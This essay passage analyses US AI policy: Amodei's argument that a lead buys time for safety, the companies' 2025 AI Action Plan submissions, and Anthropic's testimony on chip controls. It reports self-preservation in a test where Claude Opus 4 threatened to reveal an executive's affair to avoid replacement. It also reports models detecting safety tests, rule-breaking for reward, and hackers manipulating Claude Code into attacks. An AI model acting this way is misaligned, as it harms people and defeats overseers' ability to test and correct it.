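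The policy could also create the race it is meant to win. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. A race would make both countries more secretive and less able to work together on safety. The entente strategy seems especially likely to provoke a race, since its stated aim is to isolate adversaries until they give up competing. A government that reads such a plan has good reason to build its own chips faster and to distrust any offer of talks.

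Amodei thinks China is determined to make its own chips whatever America does. He told Schneider that, as far as he knew, American officials who had tried to discuss AI safety with China had found little interest. He also expects the United States to get a better international agreement if it negotiates from strength, and he thinks a close race would give both sides the least reason for restraint.

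The dates partly support Amodei. China's plan to lead the world in AI came five years before the broad chip controls, so the controls did not create the ambition, though they may have intensified it. No one can know whether Beijing would have been more willing to talk if it could have kept buying the chips.

### Who gets to spend the lead

An example with invented numbers shows why the fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose an American company, A, is about to build an AI system powerful enough to be dangerous, and its closest Chinese competitor is 24 months behind. If A first spends six months on safety, it will still be 18 months ahead. But suppose that without export controls the Chinese company would be only three months behind. The same six months would then leave A three months behind its competitor. This is Amodei's case for the controls, and so far the arithmetic supports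 it.

But suppose A also has two American rivals, B and C, and the three companies are six months apart. The table shows the month in which each company would build the dangerous system.

| | Nobody pauses | Only A pauses | A law makes A, B and C pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Company B** | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Company C** | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| **Chinese company** | 24 | 24 | 24 |

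If only A pauses, B catches up without having done any of the extra safety work. A loses its whole lead over B, and the world gains only a six-month delay before the first unsafe system. The United States still has a long lead over China, but A can't use it, because the time A can give to safety work depends on how close B is.

A law requiring all three companies to do the safety work would solve this problem. None would lose ground to the others, and even C would finish six months before the Chinese company. Amodei told Schneider that Western companies can all be brought under the same law, while the United States and China cannot. In his 2026 essay, he predicted that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and wrote that legislation was the only solution.

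However, the laws he supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not make anyone pause. They mainly require large developers to disclose how they handle serious risks. In the example, A, B and C would have to describe their safety work, but none of them would have to spend six months on it. Amodei wanted to start small because the dangers were uncertain, badly designed rules could waste time without making anyone safer, and a backlash could make better laws impossible. He wanted stronger rules if stronger evidence appeared. Until then, the buffer would depend on companies choosing to slow down while their rivals kept going.

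Anthropic did accept some costs on its own. It runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and for some models these make up close to 5% of the cost of answering users. That expense is substantial, but the filters don't require a six-month delay. When Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic in December, the one point he wanted senators to remember was about access to advanced AI chips.

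Even a government that wanted to order a pause would need to know how long its lead was. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. If American officials thought they were two years ahead but could be off by a year and a half, a six-month pause might use up their whole lead, so they would probably be reluctant to order one.

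If gains in AI build on one another, as Amodei claims, companies have more reason to keep going. If AI speeds up AI research, a company would be pausing for safety in the same months that it could gain the most. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company that believes this will find it very hard to stop, and so will its rivals.

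In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner had similarly proposed that the United States build a lead and "cash in" parts of it, if necessary, to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would care about safety once it was ahead. The Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance", and they see little sign that it is concerned about whether superintelligent AI would do what people intend.

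Six months also may not be enough. Amodei offered the number as an illustration and did not try to justify it. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who expect the leader in AI to dominate the world also assume that the leader can control what it builds. If controlling superintelligence takes ten years of research, even the largest lead Amodei thinks possible is far too short, and the winner will be the first to lose control of its AI.

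Amodei is more optimistic. He rejects the claim that theory alone shows dangerous AI to be inevitable, or even probable. In January 2026 he thought Anthropic could feasibly train its model Claude that year to almost never violate the spirit of its written principles. But he also reported that one version of Claude could detect during some safety tests that it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues cited evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward. The case for using a lead to work on safety is strongest for someone who thinks the extra months are needed and would be enough to solve the problem.

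### Why Amodei thought a slowdown was untenable

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it down substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He could not see how to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce a deal. He thought that at most a "slight moderation" was realistic, and that the chip controls made it possible.

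He had made much the same argument a year earlier. Opponents of American safety laws say that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, and he told Schneider that this was "absolutely correct". He thought the controls were the best way to avoid this problem.

Amodei's reasoning is stronger against a permanent halt than against a temporary slowdown, because his own plan depends on a temporary slowdown being possible. If democracies are two years ahead, they can slow down for several months without being overtaken, even if China does not slow down. His disagreement with people who wanted a short pause was therefore largely about how long it should last, how large the lead was, and whether a law should require it.

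His point about enforcement is also weaker than it seems. He argued that it would be hard to smuggle a million chips into China or hide a hundred-billion-dollar purchase. If so, inspectors checking an agreement to slow down could look for shipments and purchases of that size. Amodei did not discuss this in the essay. Rendall and colleagues consider it an open question whether countries would accept that much monitoring. They also warn that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make inspections much less useful.

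Amodei allowed for some cooperation with China. He thought the two countries might restrain the use of AI for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. He also thought truly convincing evidence of danger could change what governments were willing to do. In the interview with Schneider, he said finding it should be the "number one task" of anyone who wanted a pause.

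But such evidence might come very late. A comment on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to the essay, illustrates this with a fictional scenario called AI 2027. In it, one model is mostly aligned with what its developers want, the next is misaligned but not hostile, and the one after that works against them. The developers therefore have no misalignment to find until the second model exists, just one generation before the hostile one.

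In January 2026 Amodei still thought the evidence was too weak to justify drastic action, though he saw "a decent chance" that this would change. He recommended only limited rules for the time being. Eight months later he asked AI companies to slow down.

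## What the companies asked for in the 2025 AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It wanted ideas for strengthening America's position as an "AI powerhouse" and keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding companies back. Comments closed on 15 March, and the White House (2025) published more than 10,000 of them in April.

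Altman and Amodei had mostly chosen what to discuss and when. For the Action Plan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the same officials within a week of each other, so the differences between their answers are unlikely to come from addressing different audiences. The similarities are harder to interpret, because every company knew what this White House wanted to hear. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit a month earlier that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

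Anthropic (2025) wrote first, on 6 March. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the company's proposals on 13 March. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) is dated the same day.

### Counting China and counting catastrophe

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length in pages** | 15 | 10 | 12 |
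| **"China", "Chinese", "PRC" or "CCP"** | 36 | 6 | 2 |
| **"Adversary", "adversaries" or "adversarial"** | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| **"Loss of control", or any word beginning "catastroph" or "misalign"** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PRC stands for the People's Republic of China and CCP for the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's total of 36 includes one phrase counted twice, because Lehane gives the party's full name and then its initials.

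Transformer correctly reported that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. Its claim that OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal is true of the five main proposals, but not of everything inside them. For example, Lehane's two detailed pages on government use of AI never name China, though in his summary he warns of Beijing's "ambitious targets" for AI in its own administration and military. He also wanted families to be able to spend tax-free education savings on training electricians, which has little to do with China beyond the need for electricians at data centers.

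OpenAI named China six times as often as Anthropic did, but Anthropic made the more detailed case for keeping chips out of China. Anthropic tended to write about "adversaries" instead of naming the country, so counting mentions of China gives a misleading comparison of the two companies' chip policies.

Google's two mentions of China are both about patents, but its earlier statements suggest it was interested in the rivalry. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI development. In the March submission, the company wrote about "American values" instead and did not mention democracy.

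All three companies employed people who had signed the extinction statement, but none of their submissions used any of the search terms for catastrophe. Platformer counted the word "safety" once in OpenAI's submission and once in Google's, but OpenAI's used it three times: in the name of the AI Safety Institute, in a phrase about standards bodies, and in a request that foreign regulators adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies". Anthropic's submission used the word only in the names of safety institutes and in the title of a report in a footnote.

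### The requests and the reasons

Meta did not publish its submission but gave it to Platformer, and Microsoft set out its views on chip exports in a separate blog post. The table includes both companies' main requests.

| Company | Request | Reason given | Names China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | A voluntary federal partnership that frees companies from state laws on frontier models | State laws burden American companies more than Chinese ones | Yes |
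| | Chip exports to more countries, strict controls on China, bans on Huawei chips | Spread "democratic AI" and protect the American lead | Yes |
| | Protection for training on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the data anyway | Yes |
| | Public financing, power lines, faster permits, worker training | Compete with China's state-backed building; create jobs | Yes |
| | Faster federal approval and purchase of AI; custom models for national security | Set an example for other governments; keep pace with China | In the summary only |
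| **Anthropic** | Federal capacity to test powerful models, foreign and domestic | Models may help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | Yes |
| | Tighter chip controls and limits on exporting some model weights | Slow adversaries and keep a durable lead | Yes |
| | Stronger security at AI companies | A stolen model would undo the export controls | No |
| | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Developers might otherwise move abroad and expose their models to theft | No |
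| | AI tools throughout the federal government | Better services, productivity and national security | No |
| | Better data on AI's economic effects | Prepare for large changes in work and taxes | No |
| | Encouragement for companies to disclose how they develop, test and secure models | Government needs the information to act | No |
| **Google** | Faster permits and a better grid | Energy is the main limit on new data centers | No |
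| | Lighter export rules and better enforcement | Current rules burden American cloud companies | No |
| | Research funding, computing power for scientists, easier hiring from abroad | Keep America's scientific advantage | No |
| | Federal override of state laws on frontier models; a national privacy law | A patchwork of laws slows development | No |
| | Access to copyrighted and public data for training | AI systems need it to learn | No |
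| | Easier challenges to bad patents | Foreign owners could block American companies | Yes |
| | No liability for customers' misuse; limits on required disclosure | Developers can't see how customers use models; disclosure may expose secrets | No |
| | Faster government purchasing from several suppliers | Value for taxpayers, competition and security | No |
| | Voluntary tests by a company's home government; fewer foreign barriers | Avoid repeated testing in every market | No |
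| **Meta** | No restrictions on open-weight models | Chinese models would otherwise set the world's standard | Yes |
| **Microsoft** | Chip exports to more countries | Countries facing limits would turn to China | Yes |

Almost nothing in the table would restrict the company that asked for it. The main exceptions are Anthropic's, on testing and disclosure.

### Relief from state laws

Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that they gave China an advantage. States can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so only American companies would bear the burden of complying.

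He proposed a bargain in place of those laws. Companies could choose to work with the Commerce Department, which would test their models and compare them with foreign ones. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, easier access to government contracts, protection from liability, and exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models.

His example of such a rule was SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI had opposed the summer before. It would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them, which was one of the three things Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023. Under the voluntary scheme, the government could run tests but would have no power to stop a company from releasing a model that failed.

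OpenAI would have given up very little in the bargain. Fortune (2025) noted that most top AI companies had already volunteered for much the same tests under Biden. Fortune also reported that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, but Lehane conceded in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

The argument about China has some merit, because a state can fine a company with offices in San Francisco but can do much less about a free Chinese model that its residents download. But Lehane did not estimate what any of the 781 bills would cost, or how many of them applied to frontier models. Without those estimates, nobody can tell whether state laws would slow American companies by a few days or by a year.

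Google asked for the same override but did not mention China in making its case. It argued that a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws would slow development and that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. It also argued that a developer should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer gives the example of a customer who uses a future version of Google's Gemini model to create a new pathogen. That is one of the central scenarios of catastrophic risk, and Google's submission covers it only as a question of who is liable.

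Anthropic made no request about state AI laws.

### Copyright

American courts allow some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission, under a doctrine called fair use. AI companies say it covers training a model on books and articles, and many copyright owners disagree. Lehane asked the government to take the companies' side. If Chinese developers had "unfettered access to data" and American companies lost fair use, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".

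Google asked for nearly the same thing. It argued that models need to learn from published work, that science would benefit, and that negotiating with every owner would be slow and unpredictable. *More on Various AI Action Plans*, a commentary on the submissions, points out that Google did not threaten that the US would lose to China if its request was refused. Meta wanted Trump to settle the matter by executive order.

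Two companies with the same commercial need made the same request, but only one called it a matter of national survival. This suggests that the request came before the argument about China. Platformer adds that both OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for these policies before DeepSeek was widely known.

The argument is also weak on its merits. A company that loses a fair use case can still buy licenses, so it would face higher costs and perhaps have less data, but it would still have some. Platformer calls the idea that America would immediately lose the race "absurd". Platformer has a connection to the other side, because its writer co-hosts a podcast at the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright. But whichever side one takes on copyright, Lehane didn't explain how paying more for data would lead to losing to China.

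### Chips and the diffusion rule

The companies disagreed most about the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Fewer than 20 countries were in the top tier and could import as many advanced American chips as they liked. Most countries were in the second tier, which capped their imports. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the third tier and could not buy the chips. The rule was meant to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through other countries.

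**Anthropic** wanted to tighten the chip export rule. Under the rule, a buyer in a second-tier country could order fewer than 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a license, and these orders did not count toward the country's cap. Anthropic asked for a lower threshold because it thought smugglers could exploit this one. Thirty orders just under the limit would total about 50,000 chips, roughly as many as DeepSeek reportedly had. Anthropic also proposed that countries with a high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips. It again asked for a ban on H20 sales to China.

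**OpenAI** wanted to keep the three tiers but move most countries into the top one. Any country that promised to use AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens" could qualify, if there was little risk of its chips leaking to China. The second tier would hold only countries with a record of letting chips leak. Lehane explained this in sales terms, calling the whole world except China and its few allies the "total addressable market." He also suggested that controls on China could cover chips for running models at scale and for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Anthropic described the dangers of the H20 chip in almost the same way, so the two companies were closer on China than their tone suggests.

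**Google** thought the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies and might backfire. Google is one of those companies.

**Microsoft**, which also rents out computing power around the world, wanted more countries in the top tier. It warned that the rule would otherwise become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft warns Trump against ‘strategic misstep’ in AI race* (2025). But it also wanted stricter enforcement of the part that limits advanced chips to data centers the government has certified as secure.

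Anthropic cited China to argue for a stricter chip export rule, while Microsoft cited it to argue for a looser one. They disagreed about whether a country that can't get enough American chips does without or buys from Huawei. Neither could prove its answer in March 2025. Each preferred the answer that suited its business, though a company could honestly reach either one.

The companies split the same way over model weights. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some weights. Meta, which gives away its Llama models, said that export controls on open models would take the United States "out of that race" and embed authoritarian values in the world's technology. As Platformer points out, Meta didn't mention that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

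### How catastrophic risk became a national security problem

Some of the shared-threat message survived in the three submissions, but in a narrower form. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, foreign or American. It asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department that had begun testing models under Biden and was losing staff at the time. It also wanted NIST to develop tests for national security risks, and the government to hire experts and get them the classified computers they would need.

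Anthropic's evidence was about biological weapons. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of their development. It had also found that DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about making such weapons, even when the user was obviously malicious, but said R1 was not yet capable enough to be a direct threat.

OpenAI and Google listed similar dangers. OpenAI's Lehane mentioned cyberattacks and "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), and Google wanted federal evaluations in the same areas. But it also complained that policymakers had for too long given "disproportionate attention to the risks".

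All of these dangers involve a human enemy, such as a terrorist, a hacker or a hostile government. The danger that AI systems might act against their developers' intentions no longer appears, nor does human extinction. A problem becomes a matter of national security when it involves an adversary, and a model escaping its developer's control doesn't involve one.

Anthropic came closest to raising loss of control. In the last item of a list about protecting AI companies from theft, it proposed studying the security needed "to ensure sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that can carry out long tasks by themselves. That might refer to loss of control, but given the rest of the list, it might equally mean keeping such models out of foreign hands.

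Anthropic did not ask what would happen if powerful AI stopped following instructions, a striking omission given how soon it expected such systems. It told the White House that they could arrive "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". (In the announcement on its website, it said it expected them in "late 2026 or early 2027".) Anthropic said such a system would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment. It called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and said it would be built during Trump's term.

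The company had not forgotten the problem. Its statement on the Paris summit, only a few weeks earlier, had mentioned loss of control. So the explanation is most likely the audience. Platformer compared Anthropic to a dog owner who hides a pill in peanut butter, because it presented AI risks to the administration in the language of national security. (The author discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.)

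The tactic is defensible because an office with the staff and computers to test whether a model helps build a virus could also test whether it tries to copy itself. Anthropic may have been asking for the right institution and giving only the reason that would persuade officials. But officials who have heard only about terrorists and hackers will look for those threats. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a copy of Anthropic's announcement, wished the company had said plainly that things could go wrong by accident, without anyone misusing AI, and that the fix might be to change what companies build as well as to test it afterwards.

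Anthropic also offered to accept a limit on itself, writing that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, "developers like Anthropic should be required to test their systems". Neither OpenAI nor Google proposed any compulsory test. However, Anthropic did not say how much evidence would trigger the requirement, even though it had just described worrying evidence from its own model. It also already ran such tests, so a requirement would have been a small burden.

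### What the Plan adopted

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, begins by declaring that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) counts more than 100 directives to federal agencies and three accompanying executive orders. One order speeds up data center construction, and another sets up a program to export American AI. Companies had asked for both. The third, which they had not asked for, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are ideologically neutral. None of the orders addresses testing models for dangerous capabilities.

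The companies got most of what they wanted on energy, permits and government use of AI. Meta also did well on open models. The White House wrote that these models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and it let developers decide whether to release them.

OpenAI and Google got only part of what they asked for on state AI laws. Under the plan, agencies that award AI funding are to consider a state's AI laws and limit the money if those laws might make it less effective. But the White House wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan therefore puts pressure on states without overriding their laws, and the fight over preemption continued in Congress and the states.

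**Copyright.** None of the Plan's 30 policy headings concerns it, although OpenAI, Google and Meta had all asked for help.

By July Trump had already rescinded the diffusion rule on chip exports. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes the change as a move from mainly restricting exports to promoting American AI abroad. This was closer to what Google and Microsoft wanted than to what Anthropic wanted, and it went further than OpenAI's request, which was only to change the rule.

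The Plan was still strict about China. The United States would keep denying its most advanced chips to foreign adversaries, and Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) explains that the Commerce Department would look for ways to verify where chips are, to keep them out of the wrong countries. Lawmakers of both parties praised the idea, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Lehane had similarly proposed partnerships to develop security features built into the hardware.

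The administration also planned new controls on parts used in chipmaking machines, according to Fenwick's *Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan Previews Changes to Export Controls*. OpenAI had again made the closest request in March, asking for controls on components used to manufacture advanced chips. Fenwick does not list a ban on the H20, Anthropic's most specific request, among the plan's actions. Six months later, the administration was easing the rules for the H200.

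Anthropic got much of what it asked for on testing. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) singles out the section on evaluating frontier models, which acknowledges that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". According to R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the government was to work with the developers to assess these risks, including cyberattacks and weaknesses in the models themselves.

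The AI Safety Institute survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Plan gave it several jobs, including checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. In 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and it renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Plan. Companies sign these agreements by choice, so the system is close to the voluntary partnership OpenAI had proposed, but it did not come with the exemption from state laws that OpenAI had wanted in return.

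The administration went further than the companies in one respect, by including a section in the Plan on investing in AI interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, and robustness here means resistance to attack, as Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) explains. People worried about loss of control have long wanted this research. None of the three companies had asked for it, though Google asked for research on safety benchmarks. The administration had no patience for hand-wringing about safety, but it at least planned to fund some of this work, so the companies may have been too cautious about what they could say to it.

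The request that the plan most clearly refused was for disclosure rules. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praised the plans for infrastructure and testing but said that strict export controls and transparency standards "remain crucial next steps". Google had asked Washington to oppose overly broad disclosure rules.

### Agreement is not influence

Anthropic also said that many of the Plan's recommendations "reflect" its submission. Many do match it, but that does not show that the submission changed anyone's mind in the White House.

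Much of what the companies won was already the administration's policy. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day and ordered a plan for American dominance. Anthropic congratulated him on making energy a "Day 1 priority" and asked him to do more on it. Officials also had more than 10,000 comments to choose from, so they could have found support for nearly any idea.

Better evidence of influence would be the Plan's adoption of a specific request that came from one company and that the administration had shown no sign of favoring. Anthropic asked Washington to make intelligence on adversaries' AI development a top priority, and the Plan has agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects". Anthropic also wanted better data on how AI affects jobs, and the Plan has the Census Bureau and other agencies study this. But any intelligence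 official would think of the first idea, and the second fits the administration's promises to American workers.

Testing is the best candidate for a company request that influenced the plan. In March, the Safety Institute's future looked doubtful after the administration's mass firings, Fortune reported. Anthropic wanted to preserve it, OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it, and Google wanted the Commerce Department to keep evaluating frontier models. By July, the institute's successor had a central role. Support from three competitors that disagree about chips gave officials a reason to keep the small office. Officials also needed someone in government who could examine DeepSeek's next model.

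Personal connections may have mattered more than the submissions. Two of the three officials who signed the Plan came from the technology business. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, which had pushed for more military spending on AI, and David Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon, Palantir and xAI, according to Transformer. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Altman each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. These ties show that the companies had access, but not that the money or friendships influenced the Plan, because an administration also appoints people who already agree with it. The Plan also left out the help on copyright that Meta and OpenAI both wanted.

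The Plan's opening line had an effect in China that no company had asked for. Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Plan came out, and a Chinese participant said that opening with a race for "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

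## Anthropic's testimony and campaign for chip controls

The AI Action Plan included much of what Anthropic wanted on testing, but not a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The company kept making its case to Congress, where its witnesses have been Dario Amodei (July 2023), Jack Clark, a co-founder and its head of policy (June 2025), and Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security (December 2025).

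All three put chip controls first among their requests. Their other requests grew weaker over time. In 2023 Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests that might slow the whole industry, and by the end of 2025 Chhabra was asking for voluntary standards.

### July 2023: tests that might slow the industry

Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee that had questioned Altman ten weeks earlier. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) grouped the dangers of AI by when he expected them. Privacy, bias and misinformation were already problems. Within two or three years, AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Later, as systems gained autonomy, they might become harder to control, and in the extreme case a powerful AI could threaten all of humanity.

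Amodei wanted the senators to concentrate on dangers two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that people can't find on Google or in a textbook. Models in 2023 could supply some of these steps, but unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, later models would supply all of them. He called the long-term dangers "at least potentially real" but thought them too abstract to address directly through policy, and suggested treating the nearer dangers as practice for them.

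He also gave a formula for AI progress that helps explain Anthropic's interest in chips, since two of its three factors are about them. The power of a model depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year, for a combined increase of six- to twentyfold a year.

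His first request was to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the finished models on companies' servers. His second was to require new models to pass safety tests during training and before release, including tests of whether a system can escape control. He warned that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and said "that this may be a necessary outcome". His third request was for money for the science of testing. Anthropic itself would have had to pass the tests and meet the cybersecurity standards he wanted for model developers.

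Amodei wrote that if the United States gave up AI, it would hand the technology to "adversaries who do not share our values", though he did not name China. He also wrote that controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". This is an early form of the argument that a lead gives time for safety, which he made a year and a half later in his *ChinaTalk* interview. In this early version, Congress would use the time to pass a law that American companies had to obey. The later versions are less clear about who would use it.

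### June 2025: "we can manage it at home"

Clark testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party at a hearing on why American AI must lead. He told members that winning the race was necessary but not enough, because the country also had to get safety right. Before the hearing, he told Semafor that there was "a whole pile of other work" to do (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025).

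Clark described misuse first and then "accident risks", meaning AI systems doing things their creators did not intend. Anthropic had given its model Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company. Emails in the test implied that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair, and in some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that this was an extreme experiment. He then said of such risks, "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

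Anthropic's March submission on the Action Plan had not mentioned risks of this kind, so Clark was more open about them. But he offered little evidence for the contrast he drew with China. He reported no test of whether DeepSeek's models resort to blackmail, and he said that models from every major AI lab had behaved much as Claude did.

His comparisons with DeepSeek were mostly about misuse, and they favored Claude only in part. DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. But Claude Sonnet 4 was much more able to help, scoring more than 80 out of 100 on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, compared with about 22 for R1.

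Clark's stronger argument was about openness. When Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should be worried about the blackmail experiment, Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it. If a Chinese model behaved the same way, he said, Americans would not know. That is a good reason to study Chinese models, but publishing a problem doesn't mean a company has solved it.

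The transcript published by the U.S. Congress (2025) shows how far Anthropic had moved since 2023:

- Representative Ro Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require outside verification. Clark said it was "too early" and that the tests had to be designed first, ideally within a year. Amodei had asked for compulsory tests two years before, and Clark expected powerful AI in about 18 months.
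- Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether safety would slow America down. Clark compared it to seat belts and airbags, which help sell cars, and said that so far he saw no tradeoff. Yet he told Khanna later that his question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".
- Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI that does its own research. Clark said nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its successor. The consequence he gave for ignoring this was that "you will lose the race".

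Clark was cautious even though his audience was not hostile. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about rogue AI, and an observer quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions* called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had held. Another witness, Mark Beall, asked for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and said that narrow talks with China, which Clark did not ask for, might become necessary.

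Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI system that the whole world would then have to deal with. Her question most directly tests the claim that America can manage the risk. She had run out of time and requested written replies, but Clark's published answers from September 2025 respond only to two other members.

### December 2025: the single point

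Chhabra most wanted a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee to remember that access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States.

The argument depends largely on computing power being "controllable." Chhabra conceded that China had more spare electricity, more science and engineering graduates, and an industrial base more than twice the size of America's. Frontier developers need energy, talent and computing power, and in his view China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. Washington can refuse to license chip exports, but it can't stop China from building power plants or training engineers.

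He asked the United States to keep Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation, out of China and to resist pressure to sell the older H200 there. He wanted allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines, including parts and servicing. He also asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from renting chips or using frontier models through the cloud, and called for the United States and its allies to agree on voluntary standards for "trusted AI".

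Chhabra raised misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developers' intentions, only under the last request, and only as a fault of Chinese models and their makers. He did not mention that American models had shown it too, although Clark had told the House this five months earlier.

Chhabra's main example of danger was a spying campaign that Anthropic had discovered in September 2025. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 organizations, and the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Chhabra presented this as a reason to keep China from leading in AI. But the hackers used an American model, so chip controls would not have stopped them, and the example better supports his request about access to models.

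Chhabra also praised the first Trump administration's chip policy and said Biden's had been too slow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* points out that Chhabra had worked for Biden.

### The H20, the H200 and the case for selling

By the time of the December hearing, the administration had decided to license the H20. The chip stayed under the limits on computing power but had plenty of fast memory, which matters most when a finished model answers users. In his written answers, Clark cited an estimate by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the H20 ran models about 20% faster than the H100, a chip the United States did not allow China to buy. He added that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025.

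Two days after Chhabra spoke against the H200, the subcommittee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat introduced a bill to write the existing limits into law (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025). Later that month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China anyway. Rules issued in January 2026 require a laboratory in the United States to test the chips before export and cap a company's exports at half the number it sells in the United States (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). Matt Pottinger, Amodei's co-author on the 2025 op-ed, told a House committee that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization.

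Nvidia and Sacks had a serious argument that the United States gains more from keeping Chinese AI dependent on American chips than from denying China those chips. They argued that developers who build their software around American chips will find it hard to switch, so Huawei will lose the customers it needs to improve its own chips. A ban, in their view, would give Huawei a huge protected market.

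Chhabra replied that Beijing would never accept the dependence. He said it aimed to rely on nobody while others relied on China, so it would buy American chips only until it could make its own. He compared this to 5G networks, where in his view Western technology filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies were strong enough to push their competitors out. Anthropic later added that China's main programs to build a chip industry began years before the export controls. It also cited an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own.

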